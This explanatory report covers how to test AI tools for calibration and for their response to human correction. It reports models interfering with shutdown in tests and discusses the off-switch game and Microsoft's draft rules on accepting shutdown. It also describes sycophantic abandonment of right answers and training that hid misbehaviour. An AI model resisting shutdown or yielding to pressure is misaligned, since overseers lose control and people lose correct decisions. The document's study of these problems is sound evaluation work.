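Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This raised every model's score under the stated penalties but lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would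 discourage a developer from adopting it.

Moon's experiments cast doubt on whether models follow the stated rule. At a target of 75%, telling 12 versions of small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, the target barely affected whether they gave it.

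The models in Kalai's experiment were far more capable and did respond to the target, so the two results are compatible. Moon's experiments still show a weakness in any test that counts only abstentions, because a supplier could raise the count by changing one line of the instructions. An assessor should also check that abstentions increase with the target and that the model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) applies stated payoffs to a model already in use, so a buyer could use the method without retraining the model. According to Moon, *I-CALM* found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for mistakes.

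Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose keeping the existing scores and adding a column for calibration. The two proposals are compatible, but developers have not widely adopted the second. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Results for models in 2026

Independent tests of stated confidence partly fill this gap.

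| Test | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench, July | Claude Opus 4.6 | Brier score | 0.103 |
| ConfidenceBench, July | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Brier score | 0.103 |
| ConfidenceBench, July | GPT-5, standard reasoning | Brier score | 0.117 |
| ConfidenceBench, July | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Brier score | 0.367 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, February | Claude Opus 4.6 | RMS calibration error | 46% |
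| Humanity's Last Exam, February | GPT-5 Pro | RMS calibration error | 49% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | RMS calibration error | 50% |
| Open conjectures, November | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | ECE | 51% |
| Open conjectures, November | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Brier score | 0.351 |

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each and ran the test three times. The questions covered mathematics, physical reasoning, exact words from books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The larger models in each family were better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

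One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, almost level with the best models. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did.

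Scale AI calculates the figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, from each model's stated confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the February results. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. In the worked example it would be 7.7%, compared with an ECE of 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the exam's questions correctly, and Gemini answered 46%. Both had done well on ConfidenceBench, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the error, since an independent investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

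In Khaitan's test, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 9 of the 87 open conjectures, or 10%, although its average stated chance of success was 62%. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have produced a better Brier score. The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these estimates to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

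The test probably exaggerates how overconfident the model is on open problems in general. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance, which tends to select the problems whose chances it overestimates most.

An agent's confidence score must come before the work starts to be useful. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks each model five times for its chance of completing a task, then compares the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. The benefits office could use such a test to decide which tasks to give an agent.

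### Setting the threshold

A buyer can derive the confidence threshold for human review from the cost of an error and the cost of a review. Moon credits the general rule to Chow (1970). Let e be the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review, and p the calibrated confidence. An automatic decision has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. If reviewers are always right, the automatic decision is cheaper when

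p > 1 − r/e.

If a review takes ten minutes and an error is as bad as losing 100 minutes, the threshold is 90%. If an error is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the threshold is 99%. The office's existing 90% rule therefore treats an error as ten times as bad as a review, which seems low if the error could cause someone to lose their home.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they decide a share h of cases wrongly, the threshold falls to 1 − r/e − h, or 88% when h is 2% and an error takes up 100 minutes. The office should measure h on files near the threshold, because these are likely to be harder than average. It may also need separate thresholds for approvals and refusals, since wrongly refusing rent support can do much more harm than wrongly paying it.

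The table shows the total minutes lost to errors and spent on reviews under the basic rule, for the 1,000 decisions in the worked example. Each review takes ten minutes.

| Tool | Error costs 40 minutes (threshold 75%) | Error costs 80 minutes (threshold 87.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or 60%, overconfident | 8,800 | 13,600 |
| Confidence of 72% for every decision | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First tool after recalibration, 80% or 60% | 8,800 | 10,000 |

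In the case where errors waste less time, the overconfident tool saves 1,200 minutes compared with the perfectly calibrated one, because it identifies 600 decisions that are safe enough to automate. In the case where errors waste more time, those 600 decisions should go to staff, but the tool's 90% confidence keeps them above the threshold. The overconfidence then wastes 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, of the office's time.

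An office with a fixed number of staff hours can instead review the claims with the lowest confidence scores first and stop when the hours run out. This requires only that the scores rank the claims well, but the office still needs calibrated scores to estimate how many errors remain in the unreviewed claims.

Natali and colleagues point out that calibration matters most near the threshold, because a small error there can change what happens to a case. An office with a threshold of 95% should therefore test a sample of rulings just above it, since many easy rulings at 99% could hide a problem there. A sample of 200 rulings would be too small to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%.

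## Laboratory tests of response to correction

Even a well-chosen threshold for sending doubtful claims to a caseworker achieves little if the caseworker's corrections have no effect. A laboratory tests a system's response by giving it both valid and mistaken corrections, knowing in advance how the system should respond to each.

### Five measures

| Question | Measure | How a laboratory obtains it |
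|---|---|---|
| Does it stop? | Time to a safe stop | Order a stop at random moments during tasks, and time how long the system takes to reach a safe state |
| Does it revise the output? | Share of valid corrections adopted | Correct wrong outputs, and count how many become right |
| Does it keep the correction? | Share of valid corrections still followed later | Start a new session and present new cases to which the correction applies, without a reminder |
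| Does it resist mistakes? | Share of mistaken corrections refused | Dispute right outputs, and count how many stay right |
| Does the change do damage elsewhere? | New errors caused by the change | Rerun cases that the system handled correctly before the correction |

An average stopping time can hide the slow stops that cause harm. Suppose an agent stops within 2 seconds in 95 of 100 trials, but takes four minutes in the other five because it is partway through a batch of rent payments. The average is only about 14 seconds. The laboratory should also report the slowest stops and check what the agent left half done. It should time overrides and reversals separately, since the draft European standard treats them as distinct functions.

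The laboratory should measure persistence as a share of all valid corrections, not just those the system adopted at first. If a system adopts 95% of valid corrections and still follows 60% of those a week later, 57% have persisted.

The laboratory has to compare individual cases before and after a correction to count the new errors it causes. Suppose the tool gets 480 of 500 past claims right before a caseworker corrects its treatment of student loans, and 478 afterwards. The correction may have fixed 8 errors and introduced 10, perhaps because the tool now ignores student grants as well. Running the uncorrected tool twice on the same claims would show how many such changes are random.

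When a system rejects an authorised caseworker's mistaken correction, the caseworker's decision should still determine the payment. The system counts as rejecting the correction if it keeps its own assessment on record and doesn't apply the mistake to other claims.

### Why one score cannot rank two systems

Suppose system A adopts 95% of valid corrections and 60% of mistaken ones, while system B adopts 80% and 10%. Adopting a valid correction turns a wrong answer into a right one, and adopting a mistaken correction does the reverse. Let w be the share of corrections that are valid, v the share of valid corrections that the system adopts, and m the share of mistaken ones that it adopts. The share of cases that end right is

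w × v + (1 − w) × (1 − m).

If 70 of 100 corrections are valid, A ends with the right answer in 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5 cases and B in 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83.

| | A: corrections adopted | A: cases that end right | B: corrections adopted | B: cases that end right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 corrections valid | 84.5 | 78.5 | 59 | 83 |
| 90 of 100 corrections valid | 91.5 | 89.5 | 73 | 81 |

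A single uptake score, the share of all corrections adopted, ranks A above B in both rows, but B does better in the first row. A does better only when more than about 77% of corrections are valid. An office could estimate its own share of valid corrections by having a second caseworker review 100 past corrections. But if 80 of them were valid, the true share could be between about 71% and 87%. That range includes 77%, so the review would not show whether A or B is better for that office.

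The choice also depends on how harmful each error is. If 90 of 100 corrections are valid, A misses 4.5 valid ones and adopts 6 mistaken ones, while B misses 18 and adopts 1. B would still be the better choice if adopting a mistaken correction were more than 2.7 times as bad as missing a valid one. That is plausible for a tool that stores corrections, because one stored mistake can affect every similar claim.

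### Accurate feedback

*Feedback Friction* measured how many valid corrections models adopt under nearly ideal conditions. One model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a second model with access to the right answer explains the mistake without giving the answer away. The first model then tries again, up to ten times.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, improved quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the gap was 3–8%. The researchers had another model classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the test and version, it attributed 63–100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear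 feedback, rather than to poor feedback or other causes.

Explanations helped a great deal. One Llama 4 model reached 73% on AIME with explanations and 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. A caseworker who reverses a ruling without giving a reason tells the system only that it was wrong, so override forms should include a field for the reason.

On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. The researchers generated 25 new answers and discarded any the model had already given. This raised accuracy but did not close the gap.

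The design did not test whether models would abandon right answers, because they received feedback only on wrong answers and the researchers kept every right one. Accuracy could therefore never fall, and a model that accepted every correction would have done very well. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

### Long conversations

People often correct a system by adding a detail they left out. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

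Models performed on average 39% worse when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Models tended to propose a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when later messages contradicted it.

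Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's better runs with its worse ones. Scores in the better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. A supplier's successful demonstration of a long conversation is therefore weak evidence of reliability, so a buyer should ask for repeated runs.

Repeating the user's information helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the details came one at a time and 91% when they came together. A final message that restated everything raised the first score to 77%. Restating all earlier details in every message raised it to 65%, but this is more practical because nobody knows which message will be the last. When a conversation with the benefits tool has gone wrong, a caseworker may get better results by starting a new one that includes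 all the facts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of capability. The modest fall in the better runs fits that view. Training can also correct the weakness at least partly. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92–100% of their performance on complete instructions, though they note that even frontier models show the gap.

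### Pressure on right answers

The question "Are you sure?" gives a model no reason to change its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which this question changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That figure combines changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases, even though most of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones.

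The wording of the challenge can also affect which model looks best. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays with 11 frontier models, replaying each conversation with and without one line of pushback to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, they found almost no correlation between how far models moved when a user asserted the opposite view and when a user merely disputed the answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answer 38 percentage points more often than no pushback did, while a mild dispute added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points.

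Models also gave way to objections far more often on questions they had previously answered inconsistently. Pooled across models, the effect was nearly 40 points larger on these questions than on those a model had always answered the same way. A test made up mostly of easy cases will therefore understate the problem on borderline claims, which caseworkers are most likely to dispute.

On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for most of the polite challenges, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without visible working, and when a user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

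Showing the working behind an answer can make a model more likely to keep it, even when the answer is wrong. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet answers presented as its own earlier ones. Sonnet was much less likely to abandon a correct answer that included a step-by-step derivation than one that gave only the result. A derivation with one corrupted step also made Sonnet more likely to defend the wrong answer when a user disputed it.

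*Room to Reconsider* gives a rule for when an unexplained challenge raises accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and k the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k,

so the challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k). In the experiment, a small Qwen model was right on 66% of questions. With room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The break-even point is 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When the researcher limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy fell slightly.

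Suppose the benefits tool had the same rates as the Qwen model with full replies, but was right on 95% of claims. If caseworkers asked "Are you sure?" about every ruling, they would reduce its accuracy by almost 11 points. They should save the question for rulings they have reason to doubt.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in factual question answering, unsupported challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, while neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking again corrected it. The kind of question may explain the contrast with the Qwen result. A model can rework a calculation or reconsider four options, but more thought won't supply a fact it never learned. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that, across six methods, making models more resistant to wrong opinions also made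 them less receptive to right ones, and that models conformed most when they had no independent way to check the answer. In the benefits office, access to the tax record or the written rules would provide such a check.

### Training against pressure

Training models to resist pushback may also make them ignore evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in four small open models. A simulated user suggested a wrong answer when the model's answer was right, and supplied a reference note supporting the right answer when the model's was wrong.

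Before any extra training, three of the models abandoned 50% to 74% of their right answers on average, and the fourth abandoned 17%. With the reference note, the four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, average correction rates were 7 to 15 percentage points lower. A caseworker who disagrees with a language model may therefore be more likely to change its answer by attaching the document than by asserting what it shows.

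Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, this reduced the share of right answers that a Llama model gave up by 33 points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected when given evidence by about 50 points. Training the models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones worked better. On another test, the share of right answers the same model gave up fell by 47 points, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 14 to 20 points. But none of the four models improved on both measures in all four tests.

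The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these rates may overstate the problem in large commercial systems. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found sycophancy rates up to 81% lower in larger models of the same family. The trade-off is still a good reason to distrust a supplier that advertises less sycophancy and reports nothing about valid corrections.

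### Corrections to agents

An agent may have acted on wrong information before the correction arrives. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey and matching invoices to orders. Each task had two versions with the same goal. In one, the agent had the final information from the start. In the other, it began with an outdated detail and received an explicit correction when it first used that detail.

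Across the 360 combinations of model and task, 52 succeeded with the final information but failed with the correction, and 20 did the opposite. Each version ran only once, so many of these differences could be random. But random differences should be about equally common in both directions, so the imbalance suggests that having to absorb a correction lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points. Three of the models completed no tasks even with the final information, so the average loss among the other models was larger.

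Another part of the experiment, relevant to reversals, used 12 tasks that required the agent to change a record. The system holding the record replied ambiguously to the agent's first attempt. When the change had not gone through, agents completed the task in 14 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 when the reply was clear. In 235 of the 310 runs with an ambiguous reply, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully tried again. If a caseworker told such an agent to restart a tenant's payment and the payment software gave an unclear reply, the tenant could easily go unpaid. A test of reversals should therefore include failed and ambiguous replies.

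Agents also change their answers under pressure. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of agents' answers, and asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. The pressure can come from other models too. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that a model was much more likely to abandon a right answer when its peers all agreed on a wrong one, and that peers who all agreed on the right answer had a smaller effect on a model that started out wrong. Adding more agents to review the benefits tool's rulings could therefore spread a mistake if each reviewer sees the others' answers before giving its own.

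### Ways to make a correction last

| Method | Speed | Persistence | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation | Immediate | Usually ends with the conversation | The model may apply the instruction where it doesn't belong |
| Stored memory | Immediate, or soon after | Lasts across sessions if the system retrieves the record and acts on it | The system may also keep mistaken or outdated corrections |
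| Retraining | Slow, because each version needs data and new tests | Stays in the model until someone changes it again | Behaviour may change in other tasks, or improve only on cases like the training data |
| Model editing | Quick for an engineer with access to the weights | Stays in the model until someone changes it again | Many edits can damage unrelated knowledge |

Storing a correction is much easier than getting a system to follow it. *TellOnce* took users' corrections from real sessions with coding agents and tested six models on 19 later tasks. Without reminders, the models followed 31.6% of the applicable preferences. An ordinary memory system raised this to 42.5%, and showing the model all the written rules raised it to 55.0%. Showing only the relevant rules gave about the same result, 54.0%. Combining rules that stated when they applied with checks on the agent's work raised the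 rate to 70.1%.

The researchers then let simulated users correct agents during practice tasks, froze what the agents had stored, and tested them on new tasks. On one benchmark, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of the users' preferences with the checked rules, 82% with the next best method and 100% with no memory. Their task scores barely changed. The preferences were for things like deleting temporary files, which is easier to check than whether a payment counts as income.

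*LiveAsset* (2026) illustrates three failures: an agent doesn't follow a stored instruction, it retrieves an outdated record although a correction exists, or it turns the correction into a rule that misinterprets what the user meant. In the third case, an automatic check would consistently enforce the wrong rule. If a caseworker wrote "ignore this loan" and the tool stored "ignore loans", the laboratory would find the error only by testing claims to which the correction should not apply.

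Mistaken corrections are hard to remove from an agent's memory. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, two messages that asked the agent to edit its notes reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent system and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. About three quarters of the mistaken claims remained in the notes. Withdrawing a claim in conversation lowered failures on the same subject by only about 3 percentage points. An assessor should therefore test the agent's later behaviour and read its notes.

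Retraining changes the model itself, but its effects may be narrow. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test. Misbehaviour fell on that test but not on separate audits, so the training had mainly made the problem harder to detect. Training on documents about the model's principles, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, carried over better to other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He adds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

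These findings suggest how to test a retrained tool, although they concern character and ethics rather than benefit rules. If the supplier trained the tool on student loans shown on payslips, the test should include loans shown on bank statements or in university letters. The earlier tests of robustness and calibration also need repeating.

In model editing, engineers change selected weights to alter a particular fact. *Feedback Friction* summarises earlier research in which a handful of edits worked, but further edits made models worse at unrelated questions. That would be a serious limit for an office that makes dozens of corrections a month. It would be more practical to store each approved correction at once, include it in the next retraining, and delete the stored copy only after the new version passes testing without it.

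### Accepting shutdown and objecting

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and developers have begun to write rules against this. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, which it intends to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so its requirements are not evidence of how any model behaves.

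The argument for requiring a model to obey every order to stop is that a model allowed to refuse bad orders might also refuse good ones, and the person giving the order often has no time to argue. The argument for letting a model object is that it may know something the person doesn't. Suppose a caseworker stops an agent while it is moving 50 tenants to a new payment system, and it has closed 30 old accounts but opened only 20 new ones. If the agent stops without comment, ten tenants may miss their rent payments. In the off-switch game, such private information can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. By objecting, the agent can share what it knows and leave the decision to the caseworker.

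A model that is allowed to object could persuade staff not to stop it. A developer can limit this risk by requiring the model to stop first and then object once, in writing, with facts that someone can check. A laboratory can test this requirement by ordering some stops that the model has reason to disagree with and some that it doesn't. The model should take the same time to reach a safe stop in both cases. The laboratory should also count how often an objection persuades staff to cancel a justified stop.

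## Evidence from systems in use

Testers in a laboratory can count wrongly cancelled stops because they decided beforehand which stops were justified. In a working office, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and for many decisions nobody ever learns it. Records from systems in use still have one advantage over any test, because they cover the inputs people actually send and the staff who handle them.

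### When the right answer is late or missing

If the benefits tool wrongly refuses a tenant, the office finds out only when the tenant appeals, which may take months. Of 1,000 refusals in April, staff might have reversed 10 by the end of May, 30 by the end of July and 60 by the end of October. At the end of May, a manager might therefore see an error rate of 1% for April's refusals and 6% for last autumn's, even if the tool had not improved. The manager should compare each batch after the same length of time. If staff reverse 25 of June's 1,000 refusals within a month, when the usual number is 10, something has probably changed.

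Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, and only when the tenant is persistent enough to complain. A tenant who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal, and one who is wrongly refused may borrow from relatives instead.

The tool also determines which claims the office learns the correct answers to. In the example for the calibration clause, it was wrong on 25% of the doubtful claims that staff decided, but on only about 4% of the claims it decided alone. The office could learn the second figure only from a random sample. A sample of 600 claims gives an estimate of 320 errors among 8,000 automatic decisions, but the true number could be anywhere from about 210 to 470.

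Without any answers, the office can still chart the share of photographs, the average confidence and the number of claims that go to staff. These charts can show that something has changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen.

Staff decisions are also a poor standard for measuring a tool's accuracy if staff see the tool's ruling first. As staff pay less attention, they agree with the tool more often, and its measured accuracy rises.

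### What an override rate means

Override rates are easy to collect because the software can log every override. But a low rate can mean either that the tool is nearly always right or that staff have stopped checking its output.

Let e be the share of rulings that are wrong, d the share of wrong rulings that staff catch, and f the share of right rulings that they reverse by mistake. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f, and

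share still wrong after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f.

Three invented offices have the same override rate:

| Office | Tool wrong (e) | Errors caught (d) | Right rulings reversed (f) | Override rate | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |

A blind review of rulings that staff accepted can distinguish office A from office B. A second caseworker decides a random sample of these claims without seeing the tool's ruling or the first caseworker's decision. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would find no errors in office A and about 16 in office B. Reviewing 200 claims at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

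The same sample would turn up only about one error in office C, too few to distinguish it from office A. To tell them apart, the office also needs a blind review of the overrides. In office C, about three quarters of the overrides replaced a right ruling with a wrong one, so the rulings would have been more accurate without the reviewers.

An office could instead measure d directly by planting known errors among the claims. It would have to stop any errors that staff missed from affecting payments. Time logs are weaker evidence, since a caseworker who approves a claim in eight seconds may be careless or may have an easy claim.

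A high override rate is just as ambiguous. If only 13% of a hospital's alerts are correct, doctors who override 87% of them may be overriding only the incorrect ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

The 13% figure comes from a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

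In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model that hospitals had bought. Their cohort study compared the model's predictions with what happened to hospital patients. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, identified 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts. It was also poorly calibrated and less accurate than earlier reports had suggested.

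Hospitals also could not rely on each other's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of this first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which it trains on each customer's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after they installed it. Both versions scored every patient every 15 minutes, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients, but only the second triggered alerts. For each health system, the researchers chose the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

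| Health system | AUROC | Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. This matters because a warning adds little once the doctor already suspects sepsis.

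Copying settings from another hospital is risky. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. Different thresholds don't prove that the scores are miscalibrated, since sepsis is harder to predict in some patients than in others. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and the model probably does better on such cases. Differences between the patients therefore confound any comparison of the model's quality at the two sites.

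The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. During a patient's first hour, the model has no reliable score unless there is a blood count, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. Over a whole hospital stay, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But nurses respond to alerts one at a time, and they would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A supplier and a critic could therefore quote different figures and both be correct.

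The study's hardest problem is determining which patients had sepsis. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. If the model and the doctors both miss a case, the study counts the patient as not having sepsis and the absence of an alert as correct. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which can lead to a doubtful case being recorded as sepsis and the alert being counted as correct.

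Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the second effect was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after installation, and the hospitals already had alerts from the first version. The stable rate is reassuring, but it could hide a change in which patients received the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* addresses a related weakness by testing the second version against several definitions of sepsis.

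The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives. It also began as soon as each hospital installed the model and lasted from two months at Emory to about 17 months in Oregon, so it can't show how accurate the scores will remain after several years.

### Calibration drift and ways to update

A risk score can lose its calibration without any change to the software, because patients change, treatments improve, and doctors record things differently. Suppose a hospital's score assigns a 20% risk to 1,000 patients and a 5% risk to another 4,000, and both figures are right in the first year. By the fourth year, the true rates have fallen to 12% and 3%. The score still ranks patients as well as it did, so a dashboard that tracks only ranking may show nothing wrong, while staff prepare for 400 cases when there will be 240.

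The simplest update shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). A fuller one also stretches or compresses the scores:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

With b fixed at 1, the hospital estimates only a. That is almost enough in this example, because a shift that turns 20% into 12% also turns 5% into 2.8%.

Suppose instead that the rates become 12% and 5% because one of the score's inputs has lost its predictive value. A shift that corrects the average produces 16.3% and 3.9%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Also estimating b, which gives about 0.61, corrects both rates.

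Neither update changes how the score ranks patients. If it has begun to rank them badly, the hospital needs to retrain the model, which takes far more labelled cases and means repeating the tests.

| Update | What it can correct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all scores | A general rise or fall in the outcome | The average looks right while groups are wrong |
| Shift and stretch | Scores that are also too extreme or too cautious | Needs enough cases at both high and low scores |
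| Retrain the model | Changed relationships between inputs and outcome | Needs the most data, and may introduce new errors |

A hospital should test the candidates on the most recent cases, which none of them has used, and choose the simplest one that meets its calibration limit. The maker of a medical device could set out this method in a predetermined change control plan.

Successful treatment can make any of these updates dangerous. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of some complication, the hospital treats everyone above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. The records then show 20 complications. An update that ignores treatment lowers these patients' score to 20%, the hospital stops treating them, and their risk returns to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate what each patient's risk would be without treatment. That is difficult when staff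 treat nearly everyone with a high score. Wong and colleagues note that drift caused by changes in clinicians' behaviour has no standard solution.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has one of the largest field records of any AI system. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

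On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the same company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the events behind the order. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

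The record and the order are compatible because they concern different roads and events. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Waymo also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a closure and hits nobody is not counted.

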